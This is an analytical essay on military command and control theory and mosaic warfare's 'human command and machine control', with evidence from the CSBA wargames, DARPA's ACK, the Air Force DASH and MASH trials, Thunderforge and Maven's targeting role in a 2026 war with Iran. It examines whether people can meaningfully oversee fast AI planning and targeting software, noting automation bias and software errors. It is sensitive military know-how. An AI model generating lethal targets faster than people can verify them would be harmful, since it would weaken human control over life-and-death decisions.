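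One of SAS-085's hypotheses was that a more mature force is more agile than the best single approach available to it. This is almost guaranteed in a table like this one, because adding another approach can't reduce the number of circumstances in which a force could succeed. In practice, the added approach helps only if people notice that circumstances have changed and can switch in time. If the organizations in Aceh kept trying to use the edge approach after the telephones failed, their second approach would add nothing.

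A simple count also treats all circumstances as equally likely. Suppose that communications fail 80 percent of the time, and that the four rows of the table are equally likely. Edge C2 would then succeed 20 percent of the time and de-conflicted C2 25 percent, which reverses their order. Organizations that could switch perfectly would succeed 40 percent of the time. Anyone using the measure to choose an approach therefore needs to estimate how likely each circumstance is, and an enemy will try to make the least convenient ones more common.

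British researchers working for the defense ministry found that military practitioners disagreed about what C2 agility means. They also noted that SAS-085's experiments dealt mainly with information sharing and the delegation of decisions, and called for more attention to how people think, behave and relate to one another. A table of successes and failures leaves out, for example, whether the charity's doctors trust the army enough to share a plan with it.

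### Four functions, and which of them are command

The approach space describes how people divide the work of C2 but does not list the functions involved. In their 2006 book, Alberts and Hayes named four: setting the intent, deciding participants' roles and relationships, setting rules and limits, and monitoring the situation and the progress of the work. Hepworth and colleagues use the same list to describe mission command.

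Establishing intent counts as command in almost every theory. In Aceh, this could mean deciding to reach cut-off villages before repairing the main towns. Monitoring mostly belongs to control, whether control means regulation or feedback. But assessing progress can require judgment about the aim, since the same number of deliveries might be a success or a failure depending on which villages received them.

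The two functions in between are harder to classify. The U.S. Army included structure among the elements of control in 2012, so much of the work of arranging roles and relationships would count as control. Pigeau and McCann treat inventing a new arrangement as command and working within an existing one as control. They would divide rules the same way, so a person who decides that helicopters may not fly after dark is commanding, and a dispatcher who applies the rule is controlling.

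Much of what Clark and colleagues want to give to software falls within these two functions. If a program proposes that a patrol ship and four drones work together for the night, it is proposing roles and relationships. That looks like control on the Army's 2012 list, but under Pigeau and McCann's theory it is control only if the program follows an established pattern.

Alberts and Hayes list the work of command and control without specifying who must do it. The SAS-065 group went further, noting a suggestion to replace the word "command" with "focus" in civil-military operations, and "control" with "convergence" where control is unrealistic. In Aceh, no single person had authority over the army, the navy and the charity, so they had to agree on a common aim. The suggested terms are a sensible way to describe a relief operation, but they leave out the individual responsibility that armies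 attach to command.

### Where machine control fits

SAS-065 designed its three axes for people and their organizations, and machine control could change a force's position on all three at once. Software might decide which units work together, select the information each crew receives, and remove much of the need for crews to talk to one another.

Suppose the software at the port gives one patrol ship four drones at midnight and moves two of them to the other ship an hour later. The captains have not discussed the change, and neither knows much about the other's situation. Their limited communication and knowledge of each other are close to de-conflicted C2. But the force is pooling its drones and regrouping them as conditions change, which SAS-065 associated with collaborative and edge C2. The group expected such regrouping to depend on shared awareness among the participants, whereas software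 could do it with little shared awareness between the captains.

One could instead count the software as another participant. It would then hold most of the information and perhaps many of the decision rights, which would make the force look highly centralized. Either way, the force lies off the diagonal that the five approaches follow. SAS-085 hypothesized that balanced approaches, those on the diagonal, are more agile. An unbalanced force would probably be vulnerable to software failure, because captains who depended on the software for coordination would know too little to coordinate by themselves.

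SAS-085 recognized that machines were a problem for its theory. It expected that a commander might have hundreds or thousands of intelligent agents making decisions on a very different timescale from people, and it called their integration with human forces an open question. NATO's *C2 Agility: Next Steps*, a follow-up by the group SAS-104, aimed to make agility theory better known and called for developing it for hybrid warfare, including cyber and information operations. Hepworth and colleagues, in 2026 work that is not a NATO study, deal with machines more directly by asking whether a machine can meet each of the main principles of mission command. For several principles their answer is "yes and no", depending on the machine's role and its relationship to the people around it.

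The SAS-065 model includes one arrangement that resembles human supervision of software. Under what the group called positive control, a superior sees what subordinates arrange among themselves and steps in only when it conflicts with a higher aim. A port commander could supervise the software in the same way, but it might move the drones before anyone could read its proposal. In that case, the commander would need to set limits in advance.

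Maturity may be easier to apply to machines than the three axes are. SAS-085 gave the example of a warship's last-ditch defenses, which may sometimes have to fire by themselves but need human approval in peacetime or when the situation is unclear. Similarly, the port commander might let the missile battery fire automatically during a raid, then withdraw that permission when civilian flights resumed. A mature force would practice with both high and low levels of machine control. It would also have to recognize when to switch, which would be difficult if the commander's picture of the situation came from the same software.

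## How human command and machine control works in mosaic warfare

Whether the port commander could still overrule the software depends on where the process lets a person intervene. Clark and colleagues described that process step by step in their mosaic study and built a simple version of the software for wargames.

### Who wrote the formula

Bryan Clark, Dan Patt and Harrison Schramm wrote the study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a think tank in Washington. Clark had served on submarines and worked for the head of the US Navy. Schramm, a former helicopter pilot, specialized in operations research, the mathematical study of how best to use limited resources. Patt had been deputy director of DARPA's Strategic Technology Office. *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018) credits Patt and the office's director, Tom Burns, with coining the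 term "mosaic warfare". Patt had therefore helped to invent the concept he was assessing, and DARPA paid for the study.

The phrase "human command and machine control" does not appear in Magnuson's article, which DARPA published for its 60th anniversary, or in the DARPA announcement that launched the concept, *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for “Mosaic Warfare”* (2017). But in 2019 Paschkewitz, DARPA's manager for the study, and Jensen wrote in War on the Rocks, a website on defense policy, that CSBA's wargames used a "human command-machine control" scheme. The phrase could therefore have come from either DARPA or CSBA. Paschkewitz's use of it is weak evidence that DARPA as a whole adopted it.

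The term for the software's part also varies. Clark and colleagues write "machine control" in their text, but both of their diagrams of the process label it "machine-assisted control". In 2021, Clark's *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare* used "AI-enabled machine control", while Hudson Institute's notice for an online event with Clark and Patt, *Implementing Mosaic Warfare and Decision-Centric Operations*, used "machine-assisted control".

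"Machine-assisted control" is a more accurate name for the proposal than "machine control", because people would at first do the controlling with the software's help. A commander would approve each plan, and a human staff would send out the orders. "Machine control" would fit better later, if the software sent the orders itself.

### Why smaller units call for software

Most American ships, aircraft and ground formations have their own sensors, weapons and decision-makers. Burns compared them to jigsaw pieces, which fit in only one place, unlike mosaic tiles, which can go anywhere. Clark and colleagues propose replacing some of these units with smaller ones that each do one or two jobs. For example, a frigate and several crewless vessels could replace three destroyers.

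As an invented example, suppose a commander has three destroyers that each find, select and attack targets on their own, which gives three ways to strike. If the same money instead bought six sensors, three command posts and eight weapons, and any sensor could work with any command post and any weapon, the commander would have 6 × 3 × 8, or 144, ways to strike. An enemy would have to prepare for many more kinds of attack, but the commander's staff would also have many more plans to compare. Clark and colleagues doubted that a staff could keep up, which is a large part of their case for using software.

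The figure of 144 holds only if every unit can exchange data with every other, which American forces often cannot do. Magnuson mentions reports that even the F-35A and the F-22, the US Air Force's most sophisticated fighters, could not share data stealthily. DARPA has developed software called STITCHES to translate between systems that follow different standards, and CSBA assumed in its wargames that such translation worked.

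For the wargames, Clark and colleagues moved only about 10 percent of projected procurement spending to smaller units, or less after allowing for practical limits. Clark later argued that the United States would need new planning tools no matter how much it broke up its forces.

### From task order to action

The commander first chooses an overall approach that follows the superiors' intent. At the port, the approach might be to let the enemy's boats come close at night and trap them in the narrowest part of the channel. The commander then types task orders into a computer. In the wargame version, each order included the task's nature, context, location, timing and priority, as well as how much risk the commander would accept. The commander also selects an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness. The software's predictions depend on that estimate, so a commander who expects six boats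 when twelve are coming will get plans that look safer than they are.

The software lists the units that the commander can communicate with, keeping the number small enough for one person to manage. The commander decides which of them to release to the software. The port commander might hold back two helicopters to evacuate the wounded, and the software could then not assign them to hunt minelayers, however useful they would be.

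Next, the software requests what Clark and colleagues call a bid from each released unit, which is an offer of what the unit could contribute. A bid is stronger if the unit is close, fast, in good repair, efficient and likely to succeed. Clark and colleagues compare this to Uber, whose software matches a passenger with a driver who has a suitable car and can arrive soon. A drone could calculate its own bid. The quality of a crewed ship's bid would depend on the data used to produce it, so a captain who knew that the engine overheated at high speed would need some way to include that.

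The software then uses simulations to put together one or more courses of action, each specifying the force package, tactics and movements for every task. More detailed models take longer to run, and one that takes minutes is too slow for a decision due in seconds. Clark and colleagues therefore suggest machine-learning models trained on data from earlier operations and exercises to predict whether a plan will work. But data may be scarce for some important tasks. They expect only a small amount on jamming an enemy's air defense radars, and it may come from tests against simulated radars.

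People also find it hard to trace such a model's predictions back to the data. Clark and colleagues consider it essential for the software to explain its results, for example with a picture of how the units would move, which would find and attack targets, and what communications they would need. This picture could help the port commander notice a drone route that crosses the missile battery's field of fire. However, it would not show why the software rated the plan above the alternatives.

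The commander and staff check the proposals against the strategy and the guidance from higher command. This checking limits how many tasks one commander can manage at once. A commander who dislikes all the proposals changes the task orders and runs the software again. In the wargames, this was the only option for a player who rejected every plan. Players could change the priorities, the estimate of the enemy, the amount of reconnaissance and the preference for crewed or uncrewed units, but they could not assemble a force package themselves. Clark and colleagues thought this restriction helped keep players from falling back on predictable tactics.

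With a human staff, the port commander could accept a plan but ask for one ship to stay at the breakwater. A player in the wargames would have had to find a task order that happened to produce that result. This restriction is not technically necessary, since real software could let commanders edit a plan and recalculate its chances of success.

Once the commander has chosen a plan, the staff sends out the orders. In a later version, the software does this. Units that lose contact during the operation stay out of one another's way by using their own sensors and predicting what the others are doing. Units report when they have finished a task or cannot finish it. They also report events the commander has asked to hear about, such as the arrival of an unexpected enemy force.

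All this takes time. While the commander reviews a plan, a ship it relies on may move away, lose contact or sink. Each new run of the software also adds delay, which offsets some of the speed the system is supposed to provide. Clark and colleagues still expect much less delay than with ordinary staff planning.

### How the software divides units among tasks

Clark and colleagues write that the software, unlike a human staff, could exhaustively assess combinations of units and tactics. This can't be literally true for a sizable force. If each of 30 units can either join one of five tasks or stay in reserve, there are 6³⁰, or about 2 × 10²³, ways to assign them, before considering tactics. A computer checking a billion assignments a second would need about seven million years.

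Practical software therefore needs shortcuts. When each task needs one unit and the units do not affect one another's chances of success, standard mathematical methods can find the best assignment without checking every possible one. Force packages are harder to optimize because each unit's value depends on the others in the package. An unarmed drone may be nearly useless alone but very valuable beside a ship that can fire at what the drone finds.

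CSBA's wargame software used an auction to assign units to tasks. It worked through the tasks in the commander's order of priority and chose units based on their bids. In the simplest auction of this kind, the unit with the best bid for the most important task is assigned to it, and the next task is filled from the remaining units.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. The port commander has two tasks and two units, each of which can do one task. Task A, the more important, is to stop a boat full of explosives from reaching the quays, and task B is to keep minelayers out of the channel. Unit X, a patrol ship, has a 0.9 probability of succeeding at A and 0.8 at B. Unit Y, a group of drones, has a 0.85 probability of succeeding at A and 0.3 at B.

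| Rule | Assignment | Chance that A succeeds | Chance that B succeeds | Chance that both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill A first | X to A, Y to B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Consider both tasks together | Y to A, X to B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The auction gives the patrol ship to task A because the ship is slightly better at it than the drones, even though it would be far more useful on task B. Considering both tasks together makes the commander about two and a half times as likely to succeed at both.

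The last column assumes that success at one task does not change the chance of success at the other. Bad weather might break this assumption by making both tasks harder. But however the outcomes are related, the chance that both tasks succeed is higher under joint planning (between 0.65 and 0.80) than under the auction (between 0.20 and 0.30).

The auction could still be the right choice. Its gain of 5 percentage points on task A is worth the loss of 50 on task B if success at A matters more than ten times as much as success at B. The commander might well think so if the explosives would destroy the port's only crane. But the commander has only ranked A above B, without saying how much more A matters. An auction that always fills A first will accept any loss on B for any gain on A, however small.

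A commander who noticed the problem could run the software again with B as the top priority. The patrol ship would then take B and the drones would take A, which is the better joint plan. But the commander would have to tell the software, falsely, that minelayers matter more than the explosives. If there were other tasks, the false priority could also distort how the software assigned units to them.

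Stating a minimum chance of success for each task would work better. If the commander required at least 0.8 for both, only the joint plan would qualify. If the commander insisted on 0.9 for the explosives, only the auction's plan would.

The allocation rule therefore includes a judgment about risk, which the U.S. Army counts among the commander's own decisions. The port commander could accept or reject the auction's plan, but might never learn that a different rule would have produced a better plan. The score that CSBA's software gave each proposal has a similar problem, because it combined the force's effectiveness against the enemy with how well the plan met the task orders. Somebody had to decide how much extra effectiveness would make up for a poorer match with the commander's instructions.

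CSBA used the auction in a simplified stand-in for a system that did not yet exist. A real system could plan for all the tasks together, but it would still need information about how much the commander values each task relative to the others, which a ranked list does not contain.

### What happens when communications fail

Under context-centric C3, the software has to assign units to commanders as well as tasks to units. Each unit would need a link to only one other, which would pass its messages on through the network. Network software would balance the amount of data, distance and delay, and leave out units the commander does not need.

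If a commander can no longer reach the whole force, the software divides it into cells, each with its own commander and units that can still communicate with one another. Suppose jamming cuts the port off from the eastern approaches. The captain of the patrol ship there might take command of a cell with five drones and a helicopter, while the port commander keeps everything else. The captain has no planning staff but has a copy of the software, and so can write task orders and get proposed plans in return.

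Clark and colleagues also want tasks that affect one another to stay under one commander, because separate commanders may set conflicting priorities and be unable to discuss them. At the port, clearing mines from the eastern channel and protecting the ships that clear them should have the same commander. But an enemy can jam communications between the two groups. The software would then have to split the tasks between two commanders or leave one commander responsible for units he or she cannot reach.

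The software in separate cells would share data whenever a link came back. Until then, each cell would rely on its own sensors and on models that predict what the others are doing. The predictions would probably become less reliable the longer the break lasted. Clark and colleagues also want the software to propose plans that an enemy would not expect. This conflicts with the reliance on prediction, because a friendly cell that is out of contact may also fail to predict those plans.

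### DARPA's partial version

DARPA started work on a related system before CSBA published its study. In July 2018 the agency sought proposals for a program described in its notice *Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-webs (ACK)* (2018). A kill web is a set of sensors, weapons and decision-makers that can combine in different ways to attack a target. "Cross-domain" means they may be on land, at sea, in the air, in space or in computer networks.

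On its *ACK* program page, DARPA describes the software as a decision aid for commanders who need help from units outside their own organization. A naval commander who finds a target may not know which Air Force aircraft could attack it, or what other missions the aircraft would have to give up. The software adapts methods from online commerce to match "consumers", who need something done, with "suppliers", who could do it, and connects them through a "Virtual Liaison" and a "Capability Marketplace". The commander then compares the options and chooses.

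Suppliers can offer an effect without revealing how they would produce it. A secret unit might offer to blind a radar for ten minutes without saying whether it would use jamming or a cyberattack. This protects the method but makes it harder for the commander to judge whether the offer will work.

ACK uses the bids, options and human choice that Clark and colleagues describe, but its auction is harder to run. In their process, one commander has already released the units and ranked the tasks, whereas ACK's units may belong to different services with missions of their own, and no single list of priorities covers them all. DARPA lists comparing the value of a new mission with the harm to existing ones as one of the program's three main challenges. The others are finding out what is available and comparing the options quickly.

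Tim Grayson, who succeeded Burns as director of the Strategic Technology Office, said the tool would identify a "good enough" capability, according to C4ISRNET's *A weapon system raises its hand if available under DARPA program* (2020). This is a more modest aim than assessing every combination.

The defense company BAE Systems built software for the program with Carnegie Mellon University and Uncharted Software, as Shephard Media's *BAE Systems continues ACK work* reports. The software, which BAE called "semi-autonomous", tracks the progress of planned tasks and generates options as the situation changes. DARPA awarded the company $6.5 million for a second phase. The US Air Force used ACK in a 2020 demonstration described in DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020).

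ACK covers only part of what Clark and colleagues proposed. It helps a commander find and choose units, but DARPA does not describe it as dividing a force into cells or changing who commands whom. For communications, Clark and Patt have pointed to a separate DARPA program, DyNAMO, whose software connects commanders with the forces they can reach despite jamming, including those with different radios.

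### Later work on keeping options open

In their later writing, Clark and Patt put more weight on optionality, their term for the range of useful choices open to a commander. Clark wanted the software to estimate both a plan's chance of success and its effect on the enemy's choices, and to help commanders plan a series of actions that preserves their own advantage in options.

Suppose one plan for tonight has an 80 percent chance of success but uses all twelve of the port's drones, while another has a 75 percent chance and uses six. Software that considered only tonight would recommend the first plan, but if it also considered tomorrow, it might recommend the second, because six drones would be left if the enemy came back.

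Clark and Patt, in *DoD’s JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command*, also explain that the software could work faster by adapting the closest match from a "playbook" of plans from earlier operations, real or simulated, instead of inventing every plan from scratch. This shortcut is sensible, but it is in some tension with Clark's wish for plans that go beyond past engagements and doctrine. An enemy who had studied the same operations might guess the starting point. The more the software changed a plan to avoid this, the less useful the earlier operation would be for judging whether the new plan would work.

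Clark and Patt addressed that article to Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's program for connecting forces across all the services. They criticized the Pentagon for still trying to support a fixed hierarchy. They wanted "heterarchical" networks, which have no fixed ranking and form around the commanders who can reach the most units needed for the mission. Walton, in *Gaining Decision-Making Advantage through Force Design and Mission Integration*, is friendlier to JADC2 and presents mosaic warfare as the next stages of a change that JADC2 began.

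A further proposal would give people more of the work. Clark, Patt and Walton, in *Advancing Decision-Centric Warfare*, want commanders in the field to combine units in new ways shortly before they are needed, instead of relying on packages that each service put together beforehand. Clark suggested that regional commanders have a "mission integration cell" on their staffs. Its members would judge whether a new combination was worth the extra fuel, transport and protection, and direct the change if it was. Software might still choose among the port's ships and drones each night, but people on the regional staff would have decided which kinds could work together there.

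## What wargames, trials and combat use have shown

Clark and colleagues tested their process in three wargames. DARPA and the US Air Force have since tested parts of the idea with real crews, and in 2026 American forces used AI to help select targets in a war with Iran. These cases provide a good deal of evidence about how fast software can produce options, but much less about how well people can check them.

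### Three wargames set in 2035

All three scenarios were set around 2035, against increasingly capable opponents. In the first, an American force evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helped its government resist an attempt to overthrow it. In the second, a regional power was attacking American allies, and the Americans also had side tasks such as rescuing hostages and recovering nuclear material. In the third, the Americans had to weaken a network of radars, aircraft and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya while enemy ships and submarines operated offshore.

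Two American teams played each scenario with forces of about equal total strength. The traditional team had the force the Pentagon already planned to build, and it made its plans by hand. The mosaic team had a command cell that set the strategy and three planning cells that each received a third of the small units. Every turn, each planning cell typed its task orders into the software and chose among three courses of action. A turn covered two to six hours of the simulated war.

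The organizers scripted the enemy's moves instead of having someone play the enemy, and changed them only when they judged that an American action called for it. They worked out the results with a deterministic model, in which the same choices always lead to the same outcome. This let them replay a turn to see what other choices would have done. But it also removed luck, so a plan that would fail one time in four in reality might succeed every time in the game.

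Clark and colleagues measured how many possibilities a force package presented to an enemy by counting the ways to combine its sensors, command posts and weapons into a kill chain, then taking the natural logarithm of the count. A package with four sensors, two command posts and three weapons allows 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations, for a score of ln 24, or about 3.2. Each additional point means about 2.7 times as many combinations.

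In the third wargame, at least three-quarters of the mosaic packages scored higher than three-quarters of the traditional ones. This result follows largely from dividing big units into small ones. The score also counts every combination, whether or not it would work in battle. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the games did not show whether complexity makes an enemy decide worse, because the games had no enemy commander.

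The mosaic cells planned faster and more consistently than the traditional team and carried out more actions at once. In the third game, both sides tried to attack across the whole western Indian Ocean. The traditional team lost so many of its expensive units that it could then run only one operation at a time, and it never reached its objectives. The mosaic team reached its objectives in two of the game's three phases. It lost more units, but most were small or uncrewed, and together they cost less than a third as much as the traditional team's losses.

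It's hard to tell how much of this success came from the software. The mosaic team also had a different force and more people, although Clark and colleagues note that a smaller team may work more efficiently because fewer people have to agree. The small size of the mosaic units, for example, probably did more than the team's planning to limit the damage from each loss. Separating these effects would require at least two more teams, one using software to plan for the traditional force and one planning by hand for the mosaic force. Clark and colleagues assumed that engineers had already solved the main problems of supply, communications, autonomy and the control software itself.

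### How the players treated the software's plans

The games were meant partly to test whether commanders could come to trust plans made by software. Players quickly accepted most of the plans, usually with little questioning or analysis. Clark and colleagues attribute this partly to the game's simplicity. The software lacked the simulations a real system would have, and its descriptions of the units were so basic that players had little to analyze.

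Players were more skeptical when a plan combined units in an unfamiliar way. They questioned why a package needed a particular unit, and some wanted to break packages up and use the units elsewhere. They also asked how a package would operate, which the software could not explain. Their acceptance of ordinary plans is therefore weak evidence that they would accept surprising ones, which Clark and colleagues consider a main advantage of machine control.

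The acceptance rate is also hard to interpret because players could not make their own plans. A player who disliked all three options could not know whether another run would produce better ones, so accepting a mediocre plan could be sensible. If players had been able to edit a plan or write a fourth, their edits would have shown which parts of the software's work they trusted.

The traditional team's play provides evidence about delegation to subordinate commanders as an alternative to software. In the third game, members who had played before began to assume that these commanders would work out the details themselves, as mission command intends. This let the team concentrate on the overall operation and narrowed the gap in the number of actions. But as losses mounted, the team went back to planning tactics in detail, and its fifth turn took so long that it had no time to plan a sixth.

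Delegating to people can therefore produce some of the benefit of delegating to software. Both teams' results depend on favorable assumptions, however. The traditional team assumed that its subordinates would cope, and the mosaic team assumed that its software would work.

### A live demonstration of ACK

The US Air Force used DARPA's ACK software in a demonstration with live aircraft, ships and air defense batteries from August 31 to September 4, 2020. An air commander had to stop incoming cruise missiles. According to ACK's program manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, the software analyzed thousands of options, then recommended which units to use and a prepared way of directing them, called a "play".

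The commander selected the play, and the software sent it to other computer systems, which used automated messages over the Link 16 data link to scramble fighters and intercept the missiles. Clark and colleagues had expected human staffs to send the orders at first, so in this respect the demonstration was closer to the later, more automated stage of their proposal.

ACK showed that it could connect a commander's choice to real forces, but DARPA gave no figures on how good the recommendations were, how long the commander spent on them, or whether a human staff would have chosen differently.

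### Crews with and without AI in the DASH experiments

The US Air Force began a more systematic series of tests in Las Vegas in April 2025. Each Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, lasts about two weeks and covers a small part of the work of battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The first covered how they decide which actions against a target or other object are possible, allowed and desirable.

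DASH 2, in the summer of 2025, focused on matching weapons to targets. Six company teams and one military team watched crews work without AI, wrote software to help them, and then compared the crews' performance with and without it. DASH 3, in September, covered whole courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. British and Canadian operators took part alongside Americans.

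| | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2: time to produce options | About 8 seconds | About 16 minutes |
| DASH 2: number of options | 10 | 3 |
| DASH 3: time to produce courses of action | Under 1 minute | About 19 minutes |
| DASH 3: share judged viable and tactically valid | 97% for the best software | 48% |

The DASH 2 figures come from Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) gives a much higher figure for options in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*: 30 times as many as human-only teams produced. The two accounts evidently count options differently, but neither explains how.

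The DASH 3 figures come from Henley (2026), *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force public affairs article. The quality comparison somewhat favors the software because it sets the best program against typical human performance. Even so, the gap between 97 and 48 percent is large, and the software's speed advantage is larger still. The evidence suggests that software, as well as people, can devise usable plans of this kind.

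But some of the software's plans were bad. Claude said the options in DASH 2 "weren't necessarily completely viable". In one example, the software recommended a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, which can block the sensor's view of the target. He expected people to keep checking plans for the foreseeable future, and noted that developers had only two weeks, which was too little time to build in safeguards.

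According to the Department of War, the software in DASH 2 was about as accurate as people overall. In one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. But two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be invalid, and at 90 percent, 600 would be. No crew could examine them all, so software would have to choose which few to show, and this choice could matter more than the commander's choice among them.

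DASH 3 left the problem with weather unresolved because the simulation could not fully include it, so people introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output from the AI. That is encouraging, but the cloud example was a different kind of error, in which the software left out a real condition.

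Operators in DASH 3 could build directly on the software's work, which players in the CSBA games could not. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an initial skeptic, told Henley that some of the plans were "about 80% solutions" and gave her a good starting point. The CSBA players had also spoken of "85 percent solutions". In both settings, people mainly judged and improved a draft instead of starting from nothing.

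Trust does not always grow this way. The War Zone describes earlier DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

### Linking several tools together

In May 2026, in a larger experiment called MASH, the US Air Force connected three steps it had previously tested separately. One program identified what was happening, a second matched forces to the situation and a third produced courses of action. Each program could come from a different company, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the programs.

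Before using the software, battle manager Captain Adam Sochia and his team needed 50 minutes to an hour for each tasking, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. With it, Sochia said, they could complete five or six in that time.

Linking programs can also compound their errors. Suppose each of the three programs is right 90 percent of the time, their mistakes are independent, and any mistake spoils the plan. The chain would then be right only about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A person who sees only the final plan may not notice that the first program mistook a fishing boat for a minelayer. Ohlund said that early results showed much faster decisions, but the Air Force was still analyzing the data and had not published an error rate for the chain.

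MASH also kept limits on who could order an attack. Ohlund explained that an air battle manager cannot order one in space or cyberspace, but can prepare options for the general who can. He wanted computers to prepare those options, which is close to the mosaic division of labor.

Another DASH in July 2026 put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew and changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. Such a change is a useful test because it can suddenly forbid a plan that was acceptable a minute earlier. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the researchers found the software could free up operators' attention, but gives no figures for speed or mistakes.

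The Air Force already expects the human role to shrink. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund says a person "in the loop" helps create the decision. When a person is "on the loop", the computer does the "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing" and makes all the recommendations, and the person makes some final decisions. If prioritizing includes ranking tasks, this gives the computer a larger role than Clark and colleagues' process, in which the commander sets the priorities.

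### Thunderforge and the 36 percent figure

DASH tests decisions that battle managers make in minutes, whereas Thunderforge is for planners who may work on a campaign for weeks. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, announced the project in March 2025 and hired Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft to build it. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Thunderforge would automate staff work, help draft plans and run wargames of alternative courses of action.

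Thunderforge uses several AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of steps on their own, to look for weaknesses that human planners may have missed in a plan. US forces in the Pacific tried some of its functions in a tabletop exercise that June, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*.

The best-known result appears in Newsroom America's *Breaking Defense Highlights Agentic AI for Faster Military Mission Planning* (2026). It reports that planning teams completed mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out what its orders require, 36 percent faster than control groups and with equal or better quality. The item credits the result to an unnamed "leading defense research organization" and doesn't give the date of the test or the number of planners. It also promotes an e-book by Scale AI, which helped build Thunderforge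 and benefits from a good result.

A gain of 36 percent is plausible, and modest compared with the DASH results. But without access to the original test, nobody can tell whether the teams were equally experienced, who judged the quality, or whether the judges knew which teams had used AI.

A separate experiment in Small Wars Journal compared 14 students who did mission analysis mostly by hand with a team of two who built AI agents for the job. Because there was only one team on each side, any difference in their results could have come from the software, the skill of the two students or the small size of their team.

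### Maven in the war with Iran

American forces have used AI on a much larger scale in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Their main tool was the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 project to find objects in drone video. It now combines many kinds of intelligence on one screen and helps staffs move a target through the steps that lead to a strike.

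In *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. He said they had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but also that the time needed to synchronize targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. He was presumably describing different parts of the process, so "seconds" is probably not the time from finding a target to attacking it.

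*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. This was in a demonstration several years before the Iran campaign.

Stanley's testimony shows that the military relied heavily on the software, but it is poor evidence of how well the software worked. He did not say how many targets the software had proposed, how many of those people had rejected, or how many strikes had hit the wrong place. He also did not describe Maven as dividing a force among a commander's tasks, as the mosaic software would. The campaign is better evidence about whether people can supervise fast software than about whether the mosaic process works.

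Maven also connects every level of the military, and Stanley said that its more than 50,000 users ranged from operators at the front to the president. It therefore gives senior leaders a better view of the fighting than commanders had from helicopters over Vietnam, and they face the same temptation to interfere.

The next generation of software may leave less time for checking. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, Tucker (2026) describes a tool built from AI agents and reports continuing concern about how much power such agents should have and who governs them.

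### Whether people can check targets in time

On September 16, 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that they worried the software could produce targets faster than people could confirm them.

If US forces struck 13,000 targets at an even rate over six weeks, they struck about 310 a day. At half an hour per target, 13 people working twelve-hour shifts could check each day's targets, so the total number of strikes does not prove that careful checking was impossible. But a single commander approving all 310 in a twelve-hour day would have little more than two minutes for each. In practice many commanders would share the work, but each would still depend on the people who did the checking, and on whether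 those people used anything besides the software's own data.

A strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab killed at least 175 people, mostly children. Common Dreams cites a New York Times report that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily found US forces responsible, and that the strike resulted from a targeting mistake. Democratic lawmakers asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. The reported finding does not establish that AI contributed to the mistake, since armies also struck wrong targets before they had such software.

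In July 2026, three House members proposed a bill that would require human oversight or approval of intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The bill would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. At the port, a captain would meet this standard by looking at a suspected minelayer through binoculars, but not by looking again at the same computer display.

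### Which decisions stayed with people

As far as anyone has shown, people kept the final choice in all of these cases, but the evidence for this varies greatly in strength.

| Case | What people decided | How this is known |
|---|---|---|
| CSBA wargames | The strategy, the tasks, which units to release and which of three plans to use | The rules of the games |
| ACK demonstration | Which recommended play to use | The program manager's description |
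| DASH experiments | Which options to use or improve | Accounts by officers and operators who took part |
| Iran campaign | Whether to strike each target | Statements by commanders and officials |

Admiral Brad Cooper made the clearest statement about Iran, writing on March 11, 2026, that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. This fits the Army's targeting manual, *FM 3-60*, which, as Global Security Review notes, makes commanders the final authority for approving targets and acceptable risk. But doctrine describes what commanders should do, and Cooper's statement does not show how long they spent on each target or how often they rejected one.

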